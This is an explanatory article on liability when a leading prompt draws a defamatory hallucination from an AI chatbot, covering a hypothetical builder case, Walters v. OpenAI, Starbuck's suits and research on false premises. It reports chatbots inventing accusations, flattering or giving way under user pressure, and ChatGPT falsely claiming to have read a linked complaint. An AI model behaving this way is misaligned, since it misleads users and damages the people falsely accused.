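# Who is responsible when a user's prompt draws a false statement from an AI system and the answer spreads

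## What happens between the prompt and the viral post, and who is involved?

AI chatbots sometimes give false answers, and a false answer about a real person can do lasting damage once someone copies it onto a social network and others believe it. By then, several people and companies have been involved: the person who typed the question, the business that offered the chatbot, the company that trained its underlying model, and whoever passed the answer on. Courts have only begun to work out which of them is responsible. In late 2025, the law firm Haynes Boone surveyed American lawsuits over alleged defamation by AI and found only a handful, most of them settled or unfinished.

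In a hypothetical case, a homeowner asks a chatbot why the state investigated a local builder for fraud, and names the builder. No such investigation took place. The chatbot falsely replies that the attorney general's office opened an inquiry in March 2022, after eleven customers complained of lost deposits, and that the builder settled a year later. The homeowner takes a screenshot, crops off the question and posts the answer to a neighbourhood group. Strangers copy the picture into other groups. Within a week two clients have cancelled their contracts, and the builder, who has never used a chatbot, is trying to find out why.

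Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar contractor, alleges in a lawsuit that Google's AI Overview, a machine-written summary in its search results, falsely stated that the state's attorney general had sued the firm for deceptive practices. According to *Defamation in the AI Era*, a memorandum by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the complaint describes customers cancelling contracts and claims between $110 million and $210 million in damages. Robby Starbuck, an American activist who sued Meta, says he learned from a screenshot in August 2024 what the company's chatbot was producing about him. Fortune reported that a dealership that disliked his campaign against diversity programmes at Harley-Davidson had posted the chatbot's false claims to attack him.

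### How the question gets into the answer

A chatbot writes its replies with a language model, which its developer has trained on enormous quantities of writing to predict the next word. When someone uses the chatbot, the software takes everything written so far, produces a likely next word, adds it to the text and repeats until the reply is complete. That text includes the user's question, so if the question assumes that a fraud investigation took place, the model is continuing text that already contains that assumption. In ordinary human writing, a question like "why did the state investigate him?" is usually followed by a reason, with details such as a date, an agency and customer complaints.

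Nothing in this first stage of training marks a sentence as true or false. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains that models therefore learn regular patterns, such as spelling, very well but arbitrary facts badly. When OpenAI's researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of one of their own doctoral dissertations, it confidently gave three different wrong titles. The article partly blames how developers grade their models. Most tests count only correct answers, so a model can score better by guessing than by saying "I don't know".

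Researchers use the term "hallucination" for a false statement that a model invents and presents as fact. The hallucination about the builder combines the homeowner's accusation with details the model invented, which make it look as if someone had checked the claim.

The homeowner's question is what researchers and lawyers would call a leading prompt, one that takes a claim for granted. The chatbot might well have replied that it could find no such investigation, because developers train their models further after the first stage, partly to make them more truthful. A chatbot can also produce a falsehood without a leading prompt. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia case, a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and the summary named the radio host Mark Walters as a defendant accused of embezzlement, though the suit did not involve him. But wording does affect how likely a false answer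 is. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026) reports that models leave false premises uncorrected when these appear inside a routine task, and *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) cites earlier work in which models agreed more with false health claims when the questions presupposed them more strongly.

### What each party knew and could have done

The developer, the company that trained the model, knew that its model sometimes invents facts, but it knew nothing about this particular prompt or answer. It probably also knew that false premises are a weak spot, because developers test for this. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, a report on testing before release, states that Mythos 5.1 declined to answer factual questions less often than its predecessor and so gave both more right answers and more wrong ones. Anthropic's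 card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, has a separate section on false premises.

Developers can also change how often a model guesses. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, one OpenAI model declined to answer 1% of the questions and got 75% wrong. A later one declined 52% and got 26% wrong, with almost the same share of correct answers. So the developer could have made an invented investigation less likely, though it could not have watched for this one because nobody there had heard of the builder.

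Once someone complains, the developer knows about a specific falsehood concerning a specific person. In his second suit, against Google, Starbuck alleges that he sent the company's legal department two written notices in the summer of 2025, and that all 22 statements he is suing over came after them. Whether a developer can reliably stop its model from repeating a claim after such a notice is a technical question, and Google's lawyers objected that Starbuck had not explained how the company could have fixed the problem.

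The deployer is the business that puts the model into a product the homeowner can use. It is often the model's developer, as OpenAI is for ChatGPT, but the homeowner could as easily have used an assistant on a home-repair website that rents its model from another company. The deployer decides whether the chatbot can search the web, what warnings appear beside an answer and where a wronged person can complain. It also writes the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's words, so it too can frame the answer. According to Anthropic's card, Mythos 5.1 followed system prompt instructions to assert falsehoods more often than recent Claude models did, in cases where the harm seemed low. A home-repair site that instructed its assistant always to give a confident answer would have contributed to the builder's trouble.

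The prompter, the person who typed the request, knew where the accusation came from. Perhaps a neighbour had mentioned it, or the homeowner had confused two builders or made it up. The prompter could just as easily have asked a neutral question, such as "Has the state ever investigated him?", though someone who believed the rumour would have had little reason to think of it.

The circulator is the person who posts the answer, which is a separate act from prompting it. Here the homeowner did both, and nobody else in the chain was so well placed to prevent the harm. The homeowner had seen the question and the answer together and could have checked with the attorney general's office or telephoned the builder. Cropping out the question made things worse, because readers could no longer see that the accusation came from the person asking, and it looked like something a computer had found out for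 itself. The crop may also have removed any warning beside the answer. The journalist in *Walters* established within about ninety minutes that the summary was false, but he had such warnings and a copy of the real lawsuit in front of him, and neighbours looking at a cropped picture have nothing comparable.

The crop does not destroy the evidence. Quinn Emanuel points out that chatbot cases, unlike most defamation disputes, can leave a record written at the time: what the user typed, what the chatbot answered and what the user did next. If the builder ever obtains the homeowner's chat history, he could show a court the leading question.

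Strangers who copied the screenshot are also circulators, but they had much less information, because they saw a plausible paragraph without the prompt. They could still have asked for a source or chosen not to share the picture. The host platform, the site on which the post appears, didn't know about the post until somebody reported it, and could then have labelled it or taken it down. Meanwhile, its ranking software may have shown the picture to more people because it was getting comments.

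The builder is the target, the person the false statement is about, and he found out last, from cancelled contracts. By then he could ask the homeowner for a retraction, report the post and notify the chatbot's makers, but none of this would reach everyone who saw the picture. *AI Gossip* (2025), a paper on how chatbot falsehoods about people spread, argues from an imagined case that the social damage remains even if someone later debunks the story. It also describes a journalist, Kevin Roose, who had warning that the builder lacked, because friends and readers kept sending him screenshots of chatbots that seemed hostile to him.

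### When a falsehood becomes defamation

Defamation law most directly covers false statements that injure a reputation; written defamation is called libel. *Defamation*, a guide from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, gives the usual American list of what a plaintiff must prove, which comes from the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of judge-made law. The statement must be false, assert a fact and be about the plaintiff. The defendant must have published it with some degree of fault, and in most cases it must have caused harm. State laws vary in the details.

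Most of this is easy to show in the builder's case. "The attorney general opened an inquiry in March 2022" is a false statement of fact, the answer names him, and the two lost contracts are the kind of harm that is easiest to prove. Chatbots can also attach one person's true history to another. A summary by Microsoft's Bing allegedly merged Jeffery Battle, an aerospace educator, with Jeffrey Battle, a convicted terrorist.

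In defamation law, publication means communicating the statement to at least one person other than its target. The homeowner's post to the group clearly qualifies. The chatbot's reply to the homeowner may also qualify, if a court treats the company as the speaker. The original question probably does not, because it went to software and no other person read it. If so, the homeowner published the accusation only by posting the answer.

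The level of fault a plaintiff must prove depends on whether they are a private or public figure. As the Digital Media Law Project explains, a private person must show negligence, while a public official or public figure must show actual malice. Negligence is a failure to take the care that a reasonable person would have taken in the same position. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), the Delaware ruling on Starbuck's second suit, Judge Adams quotes the Supreme Court's definition of actual malice as knowledge that the statement was false, or reckless disregard of whether it was. It does not require spite. The plaintiff must eventually prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than civil cases normally require. A builder known mainly to his customers is almost certainly a private figure, so a homeowner who posted a false story about him without checking it could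 lose on carelessness alone. If the builder were also the mayor and the story concerned his fitness for office, he would need evidence that the homeowner knew it was false or seriously doubted it.

Someone who repeats a defamatory statement generally counts as publishing it, so the homeowner cannot avoid liability just by pointing out that a chatbot wrote the words. The Daily Upside summarises Section 230, a 1996 US statute, as letting the person defamed sue the Facebook user who posted the statement but not Facebook itself. Courts have not settled whether a company gets the same protection for text that its own model wrote.

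### Cause, blame and liability

Arguments about cases like the builder's tend to mix up who caused the falsehood, who is morally to blame for it and who is legally liable. In the Google suit, for example, the company's lawyers argued that Starbuck "himself elicited at least some" of the answers and that this would "foreclose any claim for defamation", as quoted in an opinion piece hostile to Google (Mind Matters, 2025). The columnist paraphrases this as saying that if you ask the wrong question, the false answer is your fault. Both start from the claim that Starbuck's questions led to the answers, but the lawyers conclude that Google isn't liable, while the columnist takes them to mean that Starbuck is to blame.

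Part of Google's argument is legally sound. A statement received only by the person it concerns has not been published to anyone else, and someone who deliberately draws out a statement about himself may have consented to it. But this applies only when the target wrote the prompt. The builder did not, so a defendant would need some other reason to hold the homeowner's wording against him. Adams let Starbuck's suit go ahead in July 2026 without finding that Google had defamed him. Because she had to draw reasonable inferences in his favour at that stage, she declined to assume that manipulative prompts had produced what he says was the chatbot's admission of bias against him.

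The usual test of causation is whether the outcome would still have happened without a given factor. Without the homeowner's premise, the accusation probably would not have appeared. If the model had replied that it knew of no investigation, there would have been nothing to screenshot. If the homeowner had not posted the answer, only one person would have read it. Each of these was necessary, so there is no good answer to which one really caused the lost contracts, and showing that the prompt was a cause does not rule out the model as another.

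Blame depends on what people knew, what they intended and how easily they could have acted otherwise. The homeowner might have confused the builder with a firm of nearly the same name that the state did investigate. If the "homeowner" was instead a rival contractor who knew the accusation was false and wanted something official-looking to post, most people would judge him very differently, even if the prompt and the answer were identical. The developer's share of the blame is harder to weigh, because no one there meant the builder any harm. The case for blaming the developer is that it released a product it knew would sometimes invent things about people, and that case is stronger if it didn't take reasonable steps to make this rarer. Someone who thinks the benefits of chatbots justify a certain error rate will assign the developer little blame.

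Liability depends on the legal elements, which don't exactly match causation or blame. A rival who typed the malicious question but kept the answer private would deserve some blame but would owe the builder nothing, because the rival published nothing. An honest but careless neighbour might owe damages. Many people might think a host platform behaved badly if it ignored the builder's complaints for a month, but it might still be immune from suit. Who pays in practice also depends on whom the target decides to sue. Starbuck says the dealership posted the Meta screenshot to attack him, but he sued Meta, and that case settled in August 2025.

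## How much does the wording of a prompt change whether the answer is false?

The homeowner's question assumed that there was a fraud investigation, and wording like that makes a false answer several times more likely on some chatbots. In April 2026 NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, tested Le Chat, the chatbot of the French developer Mistral, on ten false claims about the war in Iran. Le Chat repeated one of the ten when the questions were neutral and six when they assumed that the claims were true (Blachez, 2026, *Mistral’s Le Chat, Europe’s Leading Artificial Intelligence Chatbot, Repeats Falsehoods*). By contrast, one voice assistant that NewsGuard tested repeated no false claims, however the testers worded the request.

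### Why wording changes the answer

Researchers use the term "framing" for the assumptions, tone and instructions in a prompt that push the answer in one direction. A model can contradict a false premise in a question, but it seems less likely to do so when the premise supplies something the task needs. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) describes a model that was given an arithmetic problem with the price missing and asked for a total in dollars. When the question mentioned that the seller, Jones, came from Ohio, the model replied that it could not determine the total. When the question instead mentioned a made-up price of $3 an item, the model multiplied that by 14 and answered 42, without remarking that the problem contained no such price. The homeowner's question, which asked why the state had investigated a builder, was more like the one with the price because it supplied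 the investigation and left only the reason missing.

A model can fail to correct a falsehood even when it has the knowledge to do so. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) tested a small model, Minerva-7B, on false versions of 25 facts, each presented in five wordings. Every prompt ended with the same question, which gave the model a chance to correct the falsehood. The model made 18 errors when the wording presupposed the falsehood and one when the wording was what the paper calls a leading question, apparently in the narrower sense of a question that suggests an answer.

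Much stronger models can behave similarly. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) tested Anthropic's Opus 5 on 40 flawed designs for beams and disks. When asked for a full answer, the model accepted 21 of them under one version of the instructions and 20 under another. When asked only whether each design was feasible, it rejected all 40 and raised no false alarms about sound designs. A chatbot might likewise have replied correctly to "Did the state investigate this builder?" and still invented a reason when the homeowner asked why.

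Training adds to this effect. After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually ask people to rate its answers and then train it to produce more of what they rated highly. If raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them, the model learns to agree, although nobody set out to teach it falsehoods. This tendency to go along with what the user appears to believe or want is called sycophancy. Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, note that early work by Perez, Sharma and others linked it to ratings.

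Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026) argue in *FramingQA* that following a false premise differs from sycophancy, because the model reasons from the premise and isn't responding to social pressure. The distinction matters to a developer looking for a remedy, but a homeowner who sees only the answer can't tell which of the two produced it.

Pressure over several turns can undo a correct first answer, as the user's objections pile up in the text that the model continues. In a conversation in *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026), a model corrected the myth that swimming straight after a meal causes dangerous cramps, held its position through three rounds of objections, then endorsed the myth on the fifth turn. A screenshot of that last answer would show none of the earlier ones. The user doesn't need to supply any evidence. *Are You Sure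 You're Sure?* (2026) cites an earlier experiment by Laban and colleagues in which simply asking "are you sure?" reversed an average of 46% of answers across ten models and seven tasks.

Asking for a short answer can also make a false one more likely, because explaining that an investigation never happened takes more words than giving a date for it. *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark in which Giskard, a Paris company that tests AI systems, examined this effect in 17 models. The technology site DIGIT quotes the company's finding that requests such as "answer this question briefly" made most models less reliable and, in the worst cases, reduced their resistance to hallucination by 20%.

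An instruction to be concise affects models differently. In *PROOF* (2026), which tested 18 models on questions with fixed answer options, it cut one model's accuracy by 26.5 percentage points and raised another's by 14.8. The results may be mixed partly because a model choosing among fixed options needs no room for a correction. The request for short answers often comes from the deployer, through the system prompt, rather than from the user.

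### The same claim in different words

NewsGuard's design comes closest to the builder's case. For each claim, its testers write an "innocent" prompt that asks about it neutrally, a leading prompt that asks for details, and a "malign" prompt that asks for something to share, such as a breaking news story presenting the claim as fact. In English, Le Chat gave false information for 10% of the innocent prompts, 60% of the leading ones and 80% of the malign ones. In French, the rates were 10%, 70% and 90%. In response to a leading prompt about a typhus outbreak on the French aircraft carrier *Charles de Gaulle*, Le Chat repeated the story as fact and cited a site from a network that spreads Russian propaganda.

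Each percentage is based on ten answers, so a single answer moves a rate by ten points. NewsGuard picks claims that are already spreading, and the free version of Le Chat searches the web, so the audit partly measured what the chatbot found there. A rumour that only the homeowner had heard would not have been on a propaganda site for the chatbot to cite. The scoring is also strict, because the rules in NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor* count an answer that repeats a claim as misinformation even if it urges caution. The malign prompts test whether a chatbot will write a false story on request, which is a different question because the person who asks for one is not misled by the result.

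A larger NewsGuard test found a much lower rate of false answers to ordinary questions. For *Risky AI*, Blachez, Chomnalez and Marchl (2026) put 20 false claims to three voice assistants in February 2026, using 60 prompts per assistant. ChatGPT Voice gave 13 false answers and Gemini Live gave 14. Malign prompts produced 19 of these 27. The 80 innocent and leading prompts produced the other eight, so at most a fifth of the leading prompts drew a false answer. Amazon's Alexa+ repeated none of the claims. Amazon pointed to its partnerships with news organisations and its safeguards, but the companies disclose too little about their systems for outsiders to explain the difference.

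People also ask leading questions by accident when they misremember a name or mix up two events. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today’s Headlines Through AI* (2026), by Mirac Suzgun and James Zou, describes a test of four leading models on multiple-choice questions about BBC stories published the same day. The models answered 88% to 96% of the ordinary questions correctly. When the researchers altered one detail in each question, for example by attributing a statement to the wrong person, accuracy fell to 70% for Grok 4 and to 19% for GPT-5.

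Noticing the error did not guarantee a right answer. Claude 4.5 Sonnet flagged 78% of the false details but got 46% of the questions right, while Grok 4 flagged fewer but often found the correct facts through web search. The test format may explain some of this, since a user in a real conversation might have been satisfied with the flag. The models also date from 2025 or early 2026. Still, the alterations were small, and a reader could easily have made the same mistakes.

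Seo and colleagues tested the effect of wording by giving 14 publicly downloadable models about 42,000 factual questions, each with a single correct answer, first alone and then with a suggested answer phrased in 21 different ways. The models answered 57% of the questions correctly when no answer was suggested. A wrong suggestion reduced accuracy most, to 28%, when the user presented it as a belief shared with the model ("We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?"). Attributing the wrong answer to an unnamed expert had the next largest effect, lowering accuracy by 16 percentage points. Tentative suggestions had the least effect. It made almost no difference whether users described themselves as experts or told the model not to let them down.

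In the experiment, suggestions also influenced answers more in questions about particular people, the arts and sport than in other subjects. Correct suggestions raised the accuracy of every model, so the tendency that harms the builder also helps users who happen to be right. The experiment is limited as evidence about the builder's case because one of the 14 models wrote the incorrect suggestions and was told to make them persuasive, none of the models had web search, and the user stated an opinion openly instead of building it into the question.

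*SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) cites experiments in which models agreed with users' opinions more when the users made a statement than when they asked a question.

Some of the instability has little to do with models agreeing with users. Kim and colleagues asked nine downloadable models 54,756 questions about law, medicine, finance and instructions to robots, varying the phrasing but not the facts. In their illustration, a model classifying a small-claims dispute answers yes to both "Is this a courts question?" and "This is not a courts question, correct?" Models with good average scores almost never answered every version of a case correctly.

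*PROOF* warns against reading such results as sycophancy. Under pressure from a claimed authority, one model gave wrong answers to 72% of the questions it had previously got right, but it switched to the answer the prompt suggested less than 1% of the time. If something similar happened to the homeowner, the chatbot might have accused the builder of something the homeowner had never mentioned, and it would be harder to attribute that accusation to the homeowner.

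### What developers can change

Training can quickly make a model more agreeable, as OpenAI accidentally showed when it updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update three days later and gave users an earlier version.

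*Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI's first public explanation, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. The company uses signals such as the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that people give ChatGPT's answers. The programmer Simon Willison found that explanation thin, but he welcomed the fuller one that followed and compared it to the report engineers write after an outage (Willison, 2025). The episode is good evidence that a developer can raise or lower a model's agreeableness within days. It is weaker evidence about false statements, because OpenAI described how the model treated users, not how often it accepted false premises.

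In *When helpfulness backfires* (2025), medical researchers sent five leading models illogical requests that treated equivalent drugs as different medicines. The models tended to comply even though they had the knowledge to see the mistake. The researchers then trained some models further on examples of such requests. After this training, according to ScienceBlog, GPT-4o-mini rejected every illogical request about cancer drugs and gave an accurate explanation in 79% of cases. It still did well on medical licensing exams and complied with reasonable requests.

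*Don't ‘Well, Actually’ Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) tested several methods of making models reject false premises, on four benchmarks of factual and medical questions. Every gain on questions with false premises came with a loss on sound questions, and overall accuracy fell after allowing for how common each kind is. The main cause was a fact-checking step that rejected premises merely because it couldn't verify them. The medical result with drug names doesn't contradict this, since checking a short list of names is much easier than checking any claim about anyone. If the state really had investigated a different builder and hardly any newspaper had reported it, a chatbot that rejects whatever it can't confirm might tell a worried customer that nothing had happened.

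Companies have sometimes made their chatbots answer more prompts. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that ten chatbots gave false answers to 18% of prompts in August 2024 and 35% in August 2025, while the share of prompts they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. NewsGuard attributes the change largely to web search, which made chatbots willing to answer questions about the news but exposed them to unreliable sites. According to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025), Inflection's chatbot gave false answers to 57% of the prompts in the August 2025 audit and Google's Gemini to 17%.

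Even when the wording of a prompt stays the same, the chance of a false answer can depend heavily on the product. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested a model that runs on the user's own device with 110 questions that had false premises, such as asking about a property of something that does not exist. The model invented answers to 69% of them, 42 to 62 percentage points more than comparable small models from other companies. It refused fewer than 1% of 150 answerable questions.

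### Have newer models closed the gap?

On the simplest tests, newer models have largely stopped accepting false premises. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) ran a standard test on several recent models, found that nearly all the rates of agreement were zero, and concluded that the test had become too easy to tell good models apart. The samples were very small, though, and the same models still sided with users in other ways. When people asked for advice on a personal problem, the models validated them in up to 80% of replies, compared with 30% for human respondents.

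Models still fail some harder tests. *Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering* (2026) compared 20 versions of models on questions about ten patients' health records, with five increasing levels of pressure. Larger models resisted much better than small ones, but even OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Opus 5 occasionally gave in. In the engineering test, Opus 5 accepted about half the flawed designs when it had to produce a full answer. So strong models may be more likely to miss a doubtful claim buried in a task than one stated openly in a question. The homeowner could raise the accusation against the builder either way, by asking why the state investigated him or by asking for a polite letter cancelling a contract "because of the fraud investigation".

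In July 2026 the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard tested six popular chatbots on 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran or their allies (NPR, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, 2026). They asked about each story once neutrally and once with a question that assumed it was true. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. When the testers asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, all six rejected the premise.

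NPR did not separate its results by wording. But half of its prompts were leading, so even if those prompts caused every failure, the chatbots must have debunked the false claims in about half of them. NPR also counted some cautious answers as failures. Meta AI, for example, repeated a false story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France and mentioned only in its sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation. Someone sharing the answer could crop out both that paragraph and the question.

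These results suggest that the gap between neutral and leading wording has probably narrowed on the best models, but nobody appears to have measured it by asking successive generations of models the same pairs of questions. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) found false answers to more than 28% of prompts in January 2026, down from 35% the previous August. Those figures can't show whether the gap narrowed, because each round uses different claims and the published averages combine all three kinds of prompt.

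### What the error rates mean for blame

These results partly support holding the prompter responsible. If Le Chat's English results are typical of that product, five of the six false answers to leading prompts would not have appeared with neutral wording. This average can't show what happened in a particular conversation, but it makes it plausible that the question produced the answer. It also gives users who know about the problem a reason to ask whether something happened before asking why.

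Neutral wording doesn't always prevent a false answer, however. Given either the innocent or the leading prompt, Le Chat confirmed a false story that the German chancellor had bought a Boeing 747 to convert into a "doomsday plane". Someone who asked carefully could have posted that answer in good faith, having contributed only the subject of the false claim.

Leading questions are also a normal way of asking for information. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) uses real questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and about a quarter of those questions rest on a false premise. The small models in that study answered the false-premise questions as fluently as the sound ones, so a user could not have told from the tone that anything was wrong.

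Companies sometimes object that testers choose unnatural questions. Google's spokesman told NPR that the queries were "rare" and did not represent normal use. That may well be true of questions about Russian propaganda, which most people never ask. The objection is less convincing for leading wording, since a company that offers a chatbot to the public must expect customers to have mistaken beliefs. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* defends its leading prompts on this ground and adds that some people use chatbots to confirm what they already think.

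A person who types a malign prompt bears more of the blame, because they want a false story and usually know that it is false. But the product also affects the outcome. In NewsGuard's tests, ChatGPT Voice and Gemini Live produced about half of the false scripts that testers requested, while Alexa+ produced none.

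## Does American defamation law hold the developer responsible for what a prompt drew out?

To hold a developer liable under American defamation law for a false and damaging answer, the target must also show that a reader could have taken the answer as fact and that the company was at fault. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia judge ruled for the developer in May 2025, after the parties had exchanged evidence. In *Starbuck v. Google*, a Delaware judge let the target's claim go ahead in July 2026, before that stage. The user's prompts mattered in both cases, but neither judge treated their wording as a defence in itself.

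### How ChatGPT came to name Mark Walters

OpenAI, the defendant, gives the fullest account of the conversation in its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024), which follows the chat log line by line. On 3 May 2023 the Second Amendment Foundation, an American gun-rights group, sued Washington State's attorney general, Robert Ferguson, over his office's investigation of the group. Frederick Riehl, who edited a gun-rights news site and sat on the foundation's board, had already read a press release about the suit when he pasted parts of the legal complaint into ChatGPT and asked for a summary. ChatGPT gave him an accurate one.

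Riehl then started a new conversation. This time he pasted only a link to the complaint and asked ChatGPT to read it and list the accusations against the defendant. The version he was using had no internet connection, and it replied that it could not retrieve documents. Riehl entered the link again, alone. ChatGPT apologised, said it had now reviewed the document, and described a lawsuit that accused the foundation's treasurer and chief financial officer, whom it did not name, of embezzlement. Riehl asked "can you read this" and pasted the link a third time. ChatGPT answered yes and named the defendant as Mark Walters.

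Walters, a radio host, had been Riehl's friend for more than a decade and had never been the foundation's treasurer. ChatGPT wrote the paragraph about him that Riehl asked for. According to *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (Walters, 2025), it also produced the complete text of a complaint in an imaginary case called *Gottlieb v. Walters*. Alan Gottlieb is the head of the foundation.

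Riehl's prompts did not suggest that Walters had stolen anything, so they were not leading like the homeowner's. But he kept making his request after ChatGPT responded that it could not fulfill it, and it could comply only by making up a document. The link's text included the foundation's initials and the word "Complaint", which may have been most of the information the model had.

Riehl looked online for news of the embezzlement and found none. The case number ChatGPT gave him belonged to an unrelated case. He called Gottlieb, who told him the story was invented. When Riehl then challenged ChatGPT, it still answered that the document "appears to be a genuine legal complaint". Riehl never published the accusation, and when he and Walters entered the same prompts the next day, the error did not recur. Walters sued a month later without telling OpenAI about the mistake first.

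OpenAI first argued, in a motion to dismiss the case, that ChatGPT is a tool that helps people write, that the user owns the resulting text, and that drafting something for a user is not publication. If courts agreed, developers would rarely face defamation suits over answers, because the law would treat each falsehood as the user's own draft. The Superior Court of Gwinnett County's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff's Amended Complaint* (2024) rejected the motion without giving reasons, so it is not known what the judge thought of the argument. OpenAI did not make this argument one of its grounds when it later asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial when the evidence leaves no important fact in dispute.

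### Why Walters lost

Judge Tracie Cason granted OpenAI summary judgment on 19 May 2025. Loeb & Loeb's case summary, *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), sets out her reasons, several of which would each have ended the case alone.

Judge Cason held that the answer had no defamatory meaning. In Georgia the plaintiff must show that people could reasonably understand the statement as describing actual facts about him. Cason considered how a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would have understood the answer. ChatGPT had responded that it could not open the link, OpenAI's terms of use warned that its answers might be wrong, and Riehl knew from experience that the chatbot could produce false information. The law professor Eric Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, quotes her conclusion that such a user "would not have believed the output was stating 'actual facts'"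 without trying to verify it.

Cason added that Riehl himself had not believed the answer, a point the two sides had strongly disputed. Walters quoted Riehl's sworn testimony that the answers were "very convincing" and that "I'm clearly suspecting Mark Walters at this point". Riehl had consulted his business partner, who thought the accusations might be true, and he was sure they were false only after speaking to Gottlieb. OpenAI quoted other parts of the same testimony, in which Riehl recognised at once that he was reading "the wrong information".

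Both accounts could be accurate. Riehl saw immediately that ChatGPT was not describing the suit against Ferguson, but for a while he seems to have wondered whether it had found another, unpublicised suit against his friend. OpenAI's lawyers acknowledged this testimony in a footnote and replied that no reasonable user would have suspected this. A judge considering summary judgment must view the evidence in the light most favourable to the side opposing it, so the finding that Riehl did not believe ChatGPT looks like the weakest part of the ruling. If Riehl, a board member who had known Walters for ten years, could suspect him for part of an afternoon, a stranger might have suspected him indefinitely.

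Cason also found no negligence. According to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator isn't liable for embezzlement hallucinations that journalist didn't publish*, Walters's lawyer argued at the hearing that nobody sensible would have released a product that invents falsehoods about people. Cason answered that a publisher isn't negligent just because it knows it can make mistakes. Otherwise a developer would face strict liability, meaning liability without fault, and would have to pay for every false statement however hard it had worked to prevent them.

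Under the test she applied, Walters had to show what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done and how OpenAI had fallen short of that. He offered no evidence on either point and called no one to contradict OpenAI's expert, who testified that the company led the industry in reducing errors. Walters wrote in his brief that OpenAI had not denied being negligent, but OpenAI's brief had a section arguing that it was not negligent.

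A plaintiff with better evidence could still win on negligence. Law360's *Amicus Warns Against Immunity, Lays Out Path Forward In ChatGPT Defamation Case* describes a court brief in which a New York University law clinic suggested that plaintiffs could identify a reasonable alternative design, meaning a safer way to build the product. Plaintiffs could cite OpenAI's SimpleQA results, which show that a model that declines more questions can give far fewer wrong answers, and ask why a company shipped a model that guessed more.

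The company's lawyers would reply that every developer strikes a similar balance. Industry practice would probably favour the largest firms. Goldman notes that OpenAI more or less sets the industry standard, so it will tend to meet it, while a smaller developer may not. Arguments over the standard can also make a suit ruinously expensive.

Walters could not have won by proving negligence alone, because Cason classed him as a limited-purpose public figure. Such a person has joined a particular public controversy, in his case over gun rights, and must prove actual malice when a false statement relates to it. Walters protested that there had been no controversy about embezzlement at the foundation until ChatGPT made one up, and that a defendant cannot turn someone into a public figure by inventing the scandal. He said that tying the accusation to gun rights was like describing the fraud at Enron,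 an energy trader, as a controversy about energy. This seems a good objection, because if courts define the controversy as broadly as Cason did, an invented accusation can count as part of a debate that the target joined for different reasons.

Walters also argued that OpenAI's warnings proved actual malice. The company told every user that ChatGPT might give false information, its chief executive had joked about how little he trusted its answers, and it had kept the service running. Cason required evidence about the particular answer, and she found that Walters had none showing that anyone at OpenAI had "any way of knowing" it would probably be false. Adams quotes that phrase from her order in *Starbuck*.

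This reasoning suits newspapers better than chatbots. An editor reads an article before printing it, so a court can examine what the editor knew. No employee sees a chatbot's answer before the user does, and OpenAI told the court that checking answers in real time was not technically feasible. Walters complained that a company could escape the law by leaving people out of the process. Cason's answer on strict liability addresses part of this complaint, since a company can hardly be lying about a statement it can't see. But it leaves public figures with almost no way to prove actual malice unless someone at the company learns that the statement is false.

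On damages, Walters conceded that the answer did him no harm and that he sought no compensation for actual loss. Courts sometimes presume that a false accusation of crime injured its target, but his admission rebutted the presumption. He could not recover punitive damages either, because he had not first asked for a correction, as Georgia law requires. OpenAI's lawyers also found messages in which he celebrated the publicity the lawsuit brought him.

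Goldman thinks the case was so bad that little can be learned from it. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, also focuses on the questions it left open, since the only person who received the false answer was unusually well informed. The builder would have a far stronger case than Walters did. He is a private figure, two clients have cancelled their contracts, and the homeowner, who had no court papers to compare with the answer, apparently believed it.

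Cason's approach has the strange result that a target's claim depends partly on who receives the false statement. Walters did nothing to affect how Riehl would read the answer, yet his claim failed largely because of Riehl's knowledge and habits. If someone who knew nothing about the foundation had received the same paragraph, a jury might have decided what a reasonable reader would have believed.

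### Starbuck v. Google

Robby Starbuck's suit against Google has survived Google's motion to dismiss, but the ruling only requires Google to defend the case (Claims Journal, *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit*, 2026). For the purposes of the motion, Adams took the allegations in the complaint as true and asked whether Starbuck could possibly win, which is a low bar set by Delaware law. Federal courts ask whether a claim is plausible, which is more demanding, so the same complaint might have had more trouble there.

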